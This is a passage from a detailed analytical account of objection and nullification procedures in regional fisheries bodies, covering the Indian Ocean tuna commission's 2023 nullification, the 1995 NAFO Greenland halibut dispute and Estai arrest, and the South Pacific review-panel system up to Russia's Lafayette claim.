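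The next assessment, in 2024, found that the stock was neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively. Scientists had raised their estimate of the maximum sustainable yield from 349,000 tonnes to about 421,000, so part of the improvement may come from new calculations instead of more fish. Catches in 2024 were above even the higher estimate. When the members adopted the 2026 limits, they acknowledged uncertainties in the assessment and noted that catches at this level would reduce the spawning stock over time.

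The commission can bring all its members back under the same rules by adopting a new resolution that the objectors will accept. An old objection does not carry over, so a member that wants to stay out must object again. India objected in 2013 to the commission's rules on its register of authorised vessels, but the 2019 version binds India because it did not object again.

### Nullification and the Indian Ocean case of 2023

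Five treaties add a second stage, called nullification. If enough members object, the measure binds nobody, including the members that wanted it. The Indian Ocean and Mediterranean commissions require objections from more than a third of their members, and NAFO and the Atlantic tuna commission require them from a majority. The North-East Atlantic commission sets the threshold at three objections, however many members it has. Schatz traced the clauses to that commission's first treaty, of 1959, and found no case in which members had triggered one before 2023.

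The first case was the Indian Ocean dispute over drifting fish-aggregating devices. These are rafts with satellite buoys that fishing companies set adrift to attract fish for purse seiners, vessels that surround a school with a net. The rafts also attract young tuna, entangle sharks and turtles, and can damage reefs when they run aground.

Resolution 23/02 would have created a register of the devices. According to SeafoodSource, it would also have lowered the limit on active devices per vessel from 300 to 250 in 2024 and 200 in 2026, and banned their use for 72 days a year. Members adopted it by secret ballot on 5 February 2023. The vote was 16 to 7, and it would have fallen short of the required two-thirds if one supporter had voted against it.

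Comoros objected within weeks, which delayed entry into force by sixty days, from 9 June to 8 August. The secretariat had already changed the date by 23 February, when the IOTC circulated Oman's objection (IOTC, 2023). Kenya, Seychelles, the Philippines, the European Union, France (for its overseas territories) and Tanzania also objected.

These eight objections were not enough. The commission had thirty members, so "more than one-third" meant at least eleven. The last three came during the extra time. The list of circulars in IOTC (2023) shows that the secretariat circulated Mauritius's objection on 24 July and those of Thailand and South Korea on 8 August, the final day. Yemen had also objected in July but withdrew before the deadline. On 8 August, the IOTC informed the members that the resolution would not bind any of them (IOTC 2023).

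The extension probably decided the outcome. If the period had closed in June with eight objections, the resolution would have bound the other 22 members. Some of the late objectors might have acted sooner under an earlier deadline, but by August they could see how close the count was.

More members objected than had voted against the resolution, but the additional objectors may all have been members that had not voted for it. Fourteen of the thirty members had not voted in favour, since seven voted against, one abstained and six cast no vote. Oman was among the six. It attended remotely, and only delegates in the room could vote in a secret ballot, according to Europêche, a European fishing industry lobby that opposed the resolution. Europêche also described Kenya as the proposal's former leader, but the ballot was secret, so how Kenya voted is unknown.

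#### Whether nullification is legitimate

Schatz argues that cancelling a measure should ideally take as many members as adopting it did, because both decisions change the law for everyone. It should take at least as many as could have defeated the measure in the original vote. The Indian Ocean rule meets this minimum but not the ideal, since eleven of the thirty members undid what a two-thirds majority had lawfully decided. If members thought objections had made a measure useless, they could always revoke it by an ordinary vote.

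His criticism is strongest for the North-East Atlantic. Under the 1959 treaty, three of the fourteen signatories, about 21 per cent, could cancel a measure by objecting. For total catch limits, one objection was enough. The commission now has six members, and three can already defeat a proposal that needs a two-thirds vote. Letting three objectors cancel a measure therefore adds something only if a member changes its mind after the vote.

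He also argues that the number of objections is the wrong test for the clauses to use, because whether a measure can still work depends on which members object. Only a few Indian Ocean members had purse seiners that used the devices, and their objections alone would have removed most of the practical effect of Resolution 23/02. To cancel it for everyone, they needed the support of members whose fleets it did not affect.

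There is a reasonable case for the objection clause, because a two-thirds majority of those voting may be a small part of the membership. Only sixteen of the thirty members, or 53 per cent, supported Resolution 23/02. If all thirty had voted, eleven votes against would have defeated it. The clause thus let absent members achieve by objecting what they could have achieved by attending and voting no. Europêche added that none of the eleven states proposing the resolution had a purse-seine fishery, so they were voting for restrictions on others.

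Nullification also protects members that accept a limit only if their rivals do. Schatz thinks that extra time to object protects them better. In the Indian Ocean, though, members get the extra time only once, and two objections reached the other members on its last day. Without nullification, a member waiting to see what Thailand or South Korea did would have had almost no time to respond.

These arguments justify some safeguard against a measure with narrow support, but a minimum turnout or a higher voting threshold would provide one before adoption. Members would then know at the end of the meeting whether they had a rule, instead of waiting six months as they did in 2023.

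#### What remained and what replaced it

Members that still want a nullified measure may agree among themselves to follow it. Schatz points out that such an agreement would be a separate treaty, which the commission's compliance procedures would probably not cover. He knows of no case of members making one.

He also concludes that nullification is permanent. The North-East Atlantic treaty supports him, since it bars members from withdrawing objections once those objections have cancelled a measure. The other treaties are less clear. If nullification were temporary, any of the eleven objectors could withdraw its objection years later, reducing the count to ten and binding every member that had not objected. Practice in the Indian Ocean has not been consistent with his view. In its March 2026 list, the secretariat still describes the resolution as having "currently" eleven objections, and the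 members expressly superseded it in 2024, which would have been unnecessary if it were permanently void.

The 2019 rules stayed in force until Resolution 24/02 replaced them. The secretariat's list shows only one objection to the new resolution, from Oman. The resolution kept the idea of a register, but members were still settling the details in 2026. For instance, they disagreed about whether a vessel must report a device's position when switching off its buoy. They gave operators thirty more days of testing and set 1 July 2026 as the latest launch date, according to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026).

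At the same meeting Oman promised to withdraw its objection, according to a Europêche statement in Baird Maritime's *EU secures sustainable tuna management and fairer rules at IOTC 2026* (2026). The members also used the new yellowfin resolution to limit supply vessels, which tend the devices for the purse seiners, and applied the limits specifically to those that had objected to Resolution 24/02. Oman received an exception for one additional supply vessel until the end of 2031.

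### Counting catches instead of members

The yellowfin resolution of May 2026 also contains a different kind of cancellation clause. The resolution will not enter into force if the objectors' catch limits add up to 15 per cent or more of the total, which is about 65,530 tonnes. Members adopted it by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. It sets the total at 436,867 tonnes for each of 2027 and 2028, about 4 per cent above the scientists' recommended maximum of 421,000 tonnes.

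This clause addresses Schatz's complaint that the treaty gives every member's objection equal weight. Under the clause, the European Union, with 73,078 tonnes, could stop the resolution alone, while Comoros, Kenya, Madagascar, Somalia and Tanzania, with only 28,000 tonnes between them, could not. The treaty's own rule still applies, and because the commission had 29 members by May 2026, ten objections would now be enough to cancel a measure.

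India's objection in July moved the date of entry into force to 18 November 2026, according to IOTC (2026). Somalia then objected to the yellowfin resolution and three others on 30 July, according to a notice from IOTC (2026). India's limit is 25,000 tonnes and Somalia's is 5,000, together just under 7 per cent of the total. An objection from any one of the European Union, Maldives, Indonesia, Iran or Seychelles would take the sum past 15 per cent, so each of them has a power over the resolution that most members lack.

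If the objectors reach that threshold, the three older yellowfin plans remain in force and each member stays under the one that already binds it. Otherwise, the new limits apply to everyone except the objectors, and India and Somalia keep their 2018 and 2019 rules. The stock would still have three sets of rules, but only two members would not be bound by the newest.

The resolution also puts objectors at a disadvantage. Members may not transfer unused quota to an objector or make chartering agreements with it, and as far as possible they must not export fishing vessels to it. An objector can still refuse the catch limit. The restrictions mostly affect a state that wants to expand its fleet with foreign vessels, and would matter little to one that fishes with its own boats.

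Japan wrote to the other members about the objections in August 2026, in a letter that IOTC (2026) circulated. It accepted that the treaty gives members the right to object, but argued that members had made concessions to one another to reach agreement and that objecting afterwards would discourage compromise in future talks. The resolution gives Oman, for example, until the end of 2031 to reduce its catch to 25,000 tonnes. Other members have less reason to offer such a concession if the state that receives it can still refuse the limit afterwards.

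## The Northwest Atlantic: objections without limits, and the 1995 halibut dispute

Until 2017, NAFO's members adopted catch limits by a simple majority of the votes cast, and any member could object without giving a reason. The objector did not have to set a limit of its own, and no panel reviewed the objection. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, used this right heavily in the 1980s. The dispute over its objections ended with Canada arresting a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

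### The Community's objections

Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag report in *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic* that the Community lodged some 48 objections between 1985 and 1991. They took the figure from Canada's written pleading in a later lawsuit, so the count comes from an opponent of the Community.

Most of these objections came after Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986. Spain had a large distant-water fleet and few places to send it. Coastal states had expelled its vessels when they extended their zones to 200 miles. The Community allowed the fleet little access to Community waters, but it could still fish the high seas off Newfoundland.

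Catches of American plaice, a flatfish of the Grand Bank, could far exceed the agreed shares. In 1995 Canada told the other members that the Community had reported catching 21,161 tonnes in 1986 against a quota of 700 tonnes. In 1987 it reported 17,014 tonnes against a quota of 610, or about 28 times its share. NAFO's *Quota Table for 1987* confirms the 610 tonnes and gives Canada 47,300. If Canada caught its full quota in 1987, the two together took about a third more plaice than NAFO had allowed them.

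NAFO then lowered the limit. In its *Quota Table for 1988*, Canada's share of the same stock falls by 7,885 tonnes, less than half the amount by which the Community had exceeded its quota the year before. The Community's share of this stock was small because the traditional Spanish fleet had fished almost entirely for cod. In the 1988 table, the Community's quota for cod on the southern Grand Bank is 14,750 tonnes, not far below Canada's 19,070.

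The Council of the European Communities still restricted Community vessels' 1987 catches in the area by regulation, under Community rules that allowed the Council itself to decide how much the Community could take. A quota that an objector sets for itself is called an autonomous quota. It limits the objector's fleet, but it protects the stock only if it fits within the total that everyone else is following.

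Russia used the same method with less effect on the fish. In 1992, NAFO had given Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania one joint quota, equal to the old Soviet share. Russia objected to it in 1994 and declared its own quotas, but its delegate said that Russian catches that year had not exceeded the joint quota. The objection hurt the three Baltic states, which complained that they would have to race Russia for the same fish.

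In 1988 NAFO's members adopted a resolution warning that inappropriate objections could damage the stocks and calling on each other to avoid using the objection procedure excessively. They passed a further resolution on compliance in 1989. The treaty still allowed objections, and the Community kept making them.

### Whether objections caused the collapse

Several of the region's main stocks collapsed around 1990. Canada's quotas from NAFO fell from 99,185 tonnes in 1986 to 6,699 in 1995, and Canada counted more than 40,000 people out of work. Canada (1996) argued in its pleading that excessive objections had kept NAFO from regulating the fisheries effectively.

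*The turbot war*, an article from the fishworkers' support organisation ICSF, is written from the Canadian side and gives figures for the complaint. According to the article, European vessels had NAFO quotas totalling 164,400 tonnes between 1988 and 1994 and reported catches of 851,600 tonnes, while Canadian enforcement officers estimated the actual catch at 1,362,600 tonnes.

NAFO set no limit for Greenland halibut until 1995, and the EU reported catching about 130,700 tonnes of it from 1992 to November 1994. If the article's catch figure includes this halibut, that part exceeded no quota, but the remaining 721,000 tonnes would still be more than four times the quotas. The gap of 511,000 tonnes between reported and estimated catches is a separate problem that stricter rules on objecting would not have solved, because an objection does not entitle a vessel to hide its catch. Franckx and colleagues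 note that Spanish and Portuguese vessels misreported catches in 1993 and 1994 and that their governments seem to have punished few of them.

The claim is weakest for northern cod, because most of the Canadian jobs were lost when that fishery closed in 1992. Most of these cod lived inside Canada's zone, where Canada decided how much could be caught. According to a Government of Canada paper on the fishery, inshore fishermen had bought larger vessels, fish-finding instruments and hydraulic net haulers, and had begun setting gillnets more than 50 miles from shore. European fleets had also fished the spawning stocks hard, but they did so in the 1960s and 1970s, before the Community's objections began.

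Plaice supports Canada's case better, but NAFO's scientists had misjudged that stock too. In 1988 they reported that catch rates had dropped sharply and that the biomass was much lower than earlier assessments had estimated (NAFO 1988). Earlier limits had therefore probably been too high, and Canada held nearly all of the quota. Even a fleet that obeyed such limits would have taken too many fish.

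Two other causes appear in NAFO's records. At the 1995 meeting on halibut, Canada itself said that scientists in the 1980s had reported declines in the species greater than fishing could explain, and that cod and plaice had also moved into deeper water. According to NAFO's *Report of the General Council* (1995), the council's chairman thought vessels from non-member countries were the organisation's greatest problem.

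The Community's objections therefore made matters worse for plaice, by enough to cancel the cuts that others accepted. They do not explain the loss of the northern cod. For the other stocks, nobody has separated the effect of the objections from the effects of mistaken science, a changing ocean and Canada's own fleet.

### Dividing the Greenland halibut

As the other stocks declined, Spanish trawlers moved to Greenland halibut, a deep-water flatfish that Canadians call turbot. Spain's catch rose from 13 tonnes in 1989 to over 40,000 in 1994. In September 1994 NAFO's members set the first total allowable catch for the species, 27,000 tonnes for 1995. The EU alone had caught 44,448 tonnes in 1993. It argued that the total was too low but did not lodge an objection, and wrote the limit into its own law.

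The members still had to divide the 27,000 tonnes, and they had no agreed formula because they had never before added a stock to NAFO's quota table. They met in Brussels from 30 January to 1 February 1995, and NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995) records their debate in detail.

Canada asked for 75 per cent. It said that 73 per cent of the catch between 1977 and 1993 had come from inside its zone, or about 90 per cent without 1992 and 1993. The EU had made its largest catches in those two years, against scientific advice, while Canada had cut back. Canada argued that counting those years would reward the EU fleet for ignoring the advice. It added that 78 per cent of the halibut's habitat lay in Canadian waters, and that the number of Canadian communities landing the fish had fallen from 142 to 69 in three years.

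The EU wanted shares based on catches from 1991 to 1993, which would have given it 75.8 per cent. Its delegate said European vessels had developed a new fishery in deep water that nobody had fished before, and that Canada had caught less because its boats could not work at such depths. He saw no scientific reason to think the fish had moved out of the Canadian zone. He also asked for equal sacrifice, because the EU would have to cut its catch severely under any formula and he thought it absurd to let countries with no recent fishery increase theirs. Unemployment was above 20 per cent in the part of Spain that depended on the halibut.

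Each side had chosen the years that suited it. Canada's point about scientific advice is stronger, because a body that bases shares on recent catches encourages its members to overfish before it sets a limit. But the EU had broken no quota, since NAFO had not yet set one for halibut, and Canada's preferred formula would have left a fleet of more than thirty ships with almost nothing to do.

Other members had claims too. Russia asked for 20 per cent because of its older catches and 32 million dollars' worth of research cruises. Cuba, which had no particular interest in the fish, acted as broker:

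| Proposal | Canada | EU | Russia | Japan | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, opening | 13.2% | 75.8% | None | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| EU, final | 13.2% | 69% | None | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Cuba, first | 64.6% | 24.3% | In "others" | In "others" | 11.2% |
| Canada | 62.2% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| Cuba, adopted | 60.4% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

Cuba's two proposals differed mainly in the quotas for Russia and Japan. The second cut the EU's share from 6,500 tonnes to 3,400 and Canada's from 17,400 to 16,300, which freed 4,200 tonnes for the other members. Russia received its own quota of 3,200 tonnes and Japan one of 2,600, and both voted for the plan.

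The EU's delegate asked the chairman not to hold a vote. He predicted that Canada would win and said Canada would be responsible for the consequences. The chairman explained that without a decision, all fleets would have competed for the 27,000 tonnes until it was all caught. That would have suited the EU, whose trawlers were already on the grounds in January, while Canada's halibut season did not begin until summer.

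The members adopted Cuba's plan by six votes to five. Canada, Cuba, Iceland, Japan, Norway and Russia voted for it, and the EU, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland voted against. Denmark, for the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and South Korea abstained. One changed vote would have defeated the plan. Under NAFO's current two-thirds rule, it would have needed eight of the eleven votes. Japan's delegate called it an interim measure for 1995 and asked the members to find a fairer solution by consensus in September.

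### The EU's quota and the arrest of the *Estai*

The EU objected to the shares and set its own quota at 69 per cent of the total, the proportion it had asked for in Brussels. This came to 18,630 tonnes, more than five times the 3,400 tonnes NAFO had allocated to it.

The EU did not reject the total catch limit of 27,000 tonnes. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 850/95* (1995), which put the EU's own quota of 18,630 tonnes into law on 6 April, provided for stopping the European fishery once all fleets together had caught the limit, even if the EU had not used up its quota. But the other members had shares totalling 23,600 tonnes. If the EU caught its full quota first, the total catch would stay within the limit only if the others stopped at 8,370 tonnes and gave up most of their fish. If they took their full shares instead, the total catch would reach 42,230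 tonnes, 56 per cent above the limit.

In May 1994, Canada's parliament had empowered the government to enforce conservation rules against certain foreign vessels beyond the 200-mile line, arguing that the Grand Banks' straddling stocks were threatened with extinction. On 3 March 1995, the government used this law to ban Spanish and Portuguese vessels from fishing for Greenland halibut there. The ban went further than NAFO's decision, which had allowed the EU 3,400 tonnes.

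On 9 March Canadian officers boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai*, seized it and arrested its master. Canada released him on 12 March on bail of 8,000 Canadian dollars, and released the ship on 15 March against a bond of 500,000 dollars.

The arrest had a weak legal basis. On the high seas the flag state normally enforces the rules, and neither NAFO's convention nor any agreement with Spain allowed Canada to seize a Spanish ship. The *Estai* could not have been breaking NAFO's halibut quotas either, because they took effect on 12 May, two months after the arrest, according to NAFO's *Quota Table for 1995* (1995). Even then, they would not have bound the EU after its objection. Canada argued that the arrest was necessary because years of lawful objections and poor European enforcement had left the fish without protection, and the stock might not survive another season of waiting.

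### What each side gained in April

Canada and the EU reached a settlement on 16 April and signed it on 20 April. The *Agreement constituted in the form of an Agreed Minute* (European Community and Canada, 1995) kept the total of 27,000 tonnes but divided the stock into two areas. Canada would receive all 7,000 tonnes in the northern area, which lay largely in its own waters. The other 20,000 tonnes were for the southern area, where the European trawlers fished.

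For the rest of 1995 the EU agreed to catch no more than another 5,013 tonnes, and Canada agreed to limit its own catch to 10,000. From 1996 the two would propose to split their part of the southern quota in the ratio of ten to three in the EU's favour. In a letter attached to the agreement, the EU stated its understanding that this gave it 55.35 per cent of the southern total. If the members had applied that formula to the original 27,000 tonnes, with the same division between the areas, the shares would have changed as follows:

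| | NAFO's decision of February | Formula of April |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 16,300 tonnes | 10,321 tonnes |
| EU | 3,400 tonnes | 11,070 tonnes |
| All others | 7,300 tonnes | 5,609 tonnes |

The EU would have more than tripled its share, and Canada would have lost over a third of what it had won in the vote. The other members would also have lost fish, although they took no part in the negotiations.

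Canada obtained supervision of the fishing. The EU accepted an independent observer on every vessel in the area and satellite tracking on 35 per cent of them. Both sides agreed to propose wider inspections in port, faster action after serious violations and penalties that would deter violations. Canada offered to pay for observers on other members' vessels where this would help win their support. It also repealed the rules against Spanish and Portuguese ships. The EU insisted that Canada drop the prosecution and return the bail, the bond and the catch. Neither side gave up its position on whether the arrest was lawful.

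The other members accepted the main terms. According to NAFO's *Report of the Fisheries Commission* (1995), they agreed unanimously in June to divide the stock into the two areas for 1995. In September they approved a formula for the shares. The EU then kept to its new quota. The European Commission found that European vessels had used up the quota and closed the fishery to them in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2565/95* (1995), dated 30 October.

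It is hard to say whether the objection or the arrest did more to produce this result. The EU got better terms than NAFO had offered because its objection let it lawfully refuse the offer. But it had objected for years without accepting observers on all its ships, and it accepted them within six weeks of the arrest.

Spanish shipowners thought the EU had conceded too much and sued for compensation, arguing among other things that the EU should have objected to the 27,000-tonne total in 1994. The Court of First Instance rejected the claim in *Area Cova, SA and Others v Council of the European Union* (2001), holding that fishing companies have no right to expect a quota to continue when governments must negotiate it with other countries. A ruling in the shipowners' favour could have made it expensive for the EU not to object.

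### Why the International Court never judged the arrest

Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice on 28 March 1995. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Canada had accepted it in general, but on 10 May 1994, shortly before its parliament passed the new fisheries law, it added an exception. The exception covered disputes about conservation and management measures that Canada took against vessels fishing in NAFO's high-seas area, and the enforcement of those measures.

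Spain argued that the exception covered only lawful measures, and that the seizure did not count as a conservation measure because Canada had no right to act beyond 200 miles. Canada's lawyer replied at the hearing on 12 June 1998 that "a measure is a measure, whether lawful or not" (International Court of Justice, *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)*, hearing transcript, 1998). The exception applied only to waters beyond 200 miles, so on Spain's reading it could never apply to anything. That reading would also have required the judges to decide who was right before deciding whether they could hear the case.

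On 4 December 1998, the Court accepted Canada's position and found by twelve votes to five that it had no jurisdiction (UN Department of Public Information, *International Court of Justice, by 12 votes to 5, determines it has*, 1998). The majority stated in the judgment that interpreting the exception did not prejudge whether the acts it covered were legal (International Court of Justice, *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, 1998).

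*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bedjaoui* compares the new exception with one Canada made in 1970, which kept disputes over its claims in waters next to its coast out of the Court. Canada's 1985 declaration contained no such exception. The government restored one just as it prepared to act on the high seas, which suggests that it doubted it would win in court.

Each side had therefore lawfully avoided judgment, the EU on the quota and Canada on the arrest. Only Canadian courts examined the seizure. The owners and captain of the *Estai* sued the Canadian government, and a trial judge awarded them damages. Franckx and colleagues report that the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the award in 2007 because parliament had intended Canada to enforce its rules in NAFO's area whether or not the other members had agreed to them. The ruling settled whether the seizure was legal under Canadian law, but not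 under international law.

### The argument over reform

In 1992 Canada had proposed a procedure for settling disputes over objections, and it tried again after the halibut dispute. Delegates from ten members discussed Canada's plan in April 1997, and NAFO's *Report of the Meeting of the Working Group on Dispute Settlement Procedures* (1997) records wide disagreement among them.

Under the Canadian plan, a member could object only if it claimed that a measure conflicted with NAFO's convention or the Fish Stocks Agreement, discriminated unjustifiably against the objector, or did not take proper account of the convention's rules on sharing quotas. Any other party to the plan could challenge the objection before a panel of experts, whose decision would be binding. The panel would take about three months, so that it could rule during the same fishing season.

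Some delegates replied that the right to object was part of the bargain that had created NAFO and that members should not limit it. They questioned whether a state could be in dispute with others merely for using a treaty right. They thought a panel should examine what an objector did after objecting. The EU took the same view in its own paper, which suggested borrowing the dispute procedures of the Law of the Sea Convention for cases where an objector then failed to adopt the necessary conservation measures.

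The EU's objection to the halibut shares might well have passed Canada's test, because the EU had a serious argument about past fishing. Its decision to take 18,630 tonnes would have been much harder to defend, since it left too little for the others. A panel that could examine only the reasons for the objection might have missed that decision, which was what threatened the stock.

Any member, including one that wanted to keep its freedom to object, could also block an amendment to the convention. Canada therefore proposed a separate protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it. States that expected to use objections freely had little reason to sign.

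### The shrimp objections

The next long dispute was about northern shrimp. When NAFO began dividing the shrimp catch on the northern Grand Bank in 2000, Canada received five-sixths of the total and most other members about 1.1 per cent each. Denmark, acting for the Faroe Islands and Greenland, objected repeatedly and claimed roughly a tenth. In 2009, when the total was 30,000 tonnes, NAFO allocated Denmark 334 tonnes, and Denmark set its own quota of about 3,100.

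If every other member had fished its full share, the catch would have been about 9 per cent above the limit, far less than the potential excess in the halibut case. Canada responded by closing its ports to Faroese and Greenlandic fishing vessels. Unlike an arrest on the high seas, this required no one's permission, and it made fishing more expensive for ships that would otherwise have refuelled and unloaded in Newfoundland. The dispute became moot when the shrimp declined and NAFO stopped all directed fishing for them from 2015.

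### The amended Article XIV

NAFO's members agreed on a revised convention in 2007, but it did not enter into force until 2017, twenty-five years after Canada's first proposal. It introduced the two-thirds rule for votes and, in Article XIV, conditions on objections.

A member that objects must now give its reasons at the same time, including whether it considers the measure inconsistent with the convention or unjustifiably discriminatory, and describe the alternative measures it will take to conserve the stock. The same duties apply to a member that later opts out of a measure.

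The objector can then ask for a panel to review the case, or the Commission can vote to send it to one. The panel considers whether the objector's reasons are sound and whether the objector's alternative measures are consistent with the convention's objective and respect the other members' rights. It can recommend that the Commission keep, change or withdraw the measure, and the Commission must meet within thirty days to discuss the advice. Neither the Commission nor the objector has to follow it. A member that is still dissatisfied can start the convention's general dispute procedure, which can end in a binding ruling but may take much longer than a fishing season.

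The article combines the two positions of 1997. Objectors must give reasons, as Canada wanted, and what they do after objecting can be reviewed, as the EU wanted. Canada did not get the quick, binding decision it considered essential. While the panel works, an objector is still not bound by the measure and can fish under a quota it sets itself.

In a case like that of 1995, the EU would have had to defend its 18,630 tonnes in writing, and a panel would probably have found that this quota did not respect the other members' rights. Such a finding could have strengthened Canada's negotiating position and given both sides a neutral proposal to accept, but it would not have stopped the trawlers from fishing.

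## The South Pacific rule and Russia's objection of 2013

The South Pacific convention has stricter rules on objections than NAFO does. Every objection goes to a panel, which must report within 45 days, and the panel's findings determine what the objector must do next. Russia lodged the first objection in April 2013, less than eight months after the convention entered into force.

Australia, Chile and New Zealand began negotiating the treaty in 2006 because no organisation had the power to manage most of the region's high-seas stocks, apart from tuna and similar species. The treaty set up the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose Commission had eleven members when Russia objected. SPRFMO's most important stock was Chilean jack mackerel, a schooling fish that lives in the exclusive economic zones of Chile, Peru and Ecuador and in the high seas beyond them.

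### Voting and objecting

Under Article 16 of the convention, the Commission generally decides by consensus. If the chairperson considers that all efforts to reach consensus have failed, members can adopt a measure by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. With all eleven members voting in 2013, a measure would have needed nine votes, so blocking it would have taken at least three votes against.

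Under Article 17, a measure becomes binding 90 days after the Executive Secretary notifies the members of it. A member must object within the first 60 days. The objection exempts only that member, and only from the part it objects to, so a member can refuse its national share and remain bound by the total catch limit. The other members get no extra time to object in response, and no number of objections cancels the measure for everyone.

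A member can object only by arguing that the measure unjustifiably discriminates against it "in form or in fact", or that the measure is inconsistent with the convention, the Law of the Sea Convention or the Fish Stocks Agreement. A rule that names no state can still discriminate in fact if it affects one unfairly. A government cannot object merely because it finds a catch limit too expensive.

The objector must explain the grounds for its objection in detail and, at the same time, adopt an equivalent alternative measure that takes effect on the same date as the measure it rejects. Article 17 contains no test of equivalence, so the 2013 panel had to devise one.

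Members cannot object to emergency measures, which the Commission can adopt when fishing seriously threatens a stock. A member that disagrees can only start dispute proceedings. An emergency measure still needs consensus or a three-quarters vote and takes 90 days to become binding, and the Commission reconsiders it at the next meeting.

### The review panel

A panel normally has three members, drawn from a list of fisheries experts. The objector names one in its notice of objection, and the Commission's chairperson appoints another. The two sides then agree on the panel's chair, who may not be a national of the objecting state. If they cannot agree, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that supports arbitration between states, normally appoints one. An objector therefore cannot stall the review by rejecting every candidate.

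The panel must be in place within 30 days of the end of the objection period. It then has 30 days to hold a hearing and 45 to report, and any member of the Commission may submit arguments. The objector normally pays 70 per cent of the costs. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Oral Hearing* (2013), the Commission's chairperson, Bill Mansfield, told the hearing that the deadlines were tight because disagreements in some other fisheries bodies had dragged on for years and the stocks had suffered.

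Annex II of the convention lists what follows from each possible finding:

| What the panel finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The measure discriminates, and the alternative is equivalent | The alternative binds the objector in place of the measure |
| The measure discriminates, and the alternative would be equivalent with changes | Within 60 days the objector makes the changes or starts dispute proceedings |
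| The measure discriminates, and the alternative is not equivalent | Within 60 days the objector adopts the panel's substitute or starts dispute proceedings |
| The measure is inconsistent with the convention or the law of the sea | The Commission must hold a meeting to reconsider it. If it confirms the measure, the objector has 45 days to apply it or start dispute proceedings |
| The objection is unjustified | Within 45 days the objector applies the measure or starts dispute proceedings |
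| The objection is unjustified, but the alternative is equivalent | The alternative binds the objector until the Commission considers it at its next meeting |

An objector must accept the result immediately only if the panel approves the alternative the objector proposed. In every other case, the objector can start dispute proceedings. During those proceedings, neither the measure nor the panel's substitute binds it.

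The whole process could take about nine months, which is most of the year that an annual catch limit covers. A panel may report as late as 135 days after the members receive notice of a measure. If the panel recommends changes or a substitute, the objector can ask for an extraordinary meeting of the Commission, and if the members confirm the panel's advice there, the objector has another 60 days to comply. A determined objector could fish for a full season under its own rule, but it would then face proceedings that can end in a binding ruling.

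### The decline of the jack mackerel

Jack mackerel catches peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and Chile took most of them. They then fell steeply until 1999. After 2000, fleets from Belize, China, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Russia, South Korea and Vanuatu entered or re-entered the fishery, and their catches grew rapidly until 2007.

The negotiations may have attracted some of these ships, since past catches could count when the new organisation divided the stock. Mansfield admitted at the hearing that the negotiators had recognised this risk but acted too slowly. In May 2007 they agreed to hold the tonnage of their fleets in 2008 and 2009 to 2007 levels, but set no limit for the rest of 2007. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's transcript, about nine more vessels arrived before the year ended. Another sixteen entered over the next two years under an exemption for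 states that had fished there in the past but not in 2007.

In October 2010 the negotiators' scientific working group completed its first assessment of the stock. *Information Paper for the Review Panel* (Allen and Mansfield, 2013) reports the group's estimate that total biomass had fallen by 79 per cent since 2001, to 2.1 million tonnes. If fleets kept catching about 712,000 tonnes a year, as in 2010, the stock was certain to keep shrinking and would lose another 90 per cent by 2020. Cutting the catch by a quarter would still leave a 54 per cent chance of decline, while halving it would roughly double the stock.

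Mansfield presented these results to the delegations in January 2011. He told them that the spawning biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, was an estimated 3 per cent of what it would have been without fishing. He thought the stock was quite possibly the most depleted major stock under any regional fisheries body.

The delegations decided to limit 2011 catches to 60 per cent of those in 2010. The convention was not yet in force, so the limit was voluntary, and Cuba, the Faroe Islands, South Korea and Venezuela did not accept it. China later offered to cut its catch by 30 per cent instead of 40, although its fleet caught much less than that allowed.

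Fleets on the high seas took only 114,000 tonnes in 2011, but catches in two of the three coastal zones rose sharply, and the total reached 608,000 tonnes. This was 56 per cent more than the 390,000 tonnes that the scientists had suggested as the maximum that would give the stock some prospect of recovery. The four refusals therefore did less harm that year than the growth of fishing in national waters. For 2012, every delegation accepted a limit of 40 per cent of the 2010 catch.

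### The limit for 2013

The Commission held its first meeting in Auckland from 28 January to 1 February 2013. Scientists had seen some signs of growth in the stock, though from a very low level, and advised members to keep the total catch no higher than in 2012. The EU proposed a limit of 300,000 tonnes. A working group raised this to 360,000 tonnes because Chile was willing to let the measure cover its own waters as well as the high seas. According to Mansfield, it looked for much of the time as though members would not agree on any limit.

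They also had to divide the total. Article 21 of the convention lists ten criteria for doing so, including past catches, compliance, scientific research and the needs of coastal states. Mansfield said that working through them was not feasible at a first meeting. The members used a shortcut and gave each state the same share of the total that it had had of the reported 2010 catch. Seven of them then gave up a tenth of their tonnage to Chile, for that year only:

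| | Share based on 2010 catch (tonnes) | Final limit for 2013 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 237,551 | 249,796 |
| European Union | 34,496 | 31,046 |
| China | 32,507 | 29,256 |
| Vanuatu | 23,462 | 21,116 |
| Peru | 20,707 | 18,636 |
| Faroe Islands | 5,950 | 5,355 |
| South Korea | 4,182 | 3,764 |
| Belize | 1,145 | 1,031 |
| Russia | None | None |

Russia had reported catching 41,315 tonnes in 2010, slightly more than Peru, but received no share because the secretariat had removed this figure from its tables. Russia attributed the whole catch to one ship, the *Lafayette*, and several governments doubted that the ship could fish.

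### The evidence on the *Lafayette*

The *Lafayette* was a converted oil tanker of 49,173 gross tons. In November 2009 Russia told the interim secretariat that the ship would fish for jack mackerel that season. The secretariat's staff had seen a news report describing it as a mother ship or processing vessel, which would take on fish that other boats had caught, so they asked Russia to check. Russia replied on 10 December that the *Lafayette* would fish as a midwater trawler.

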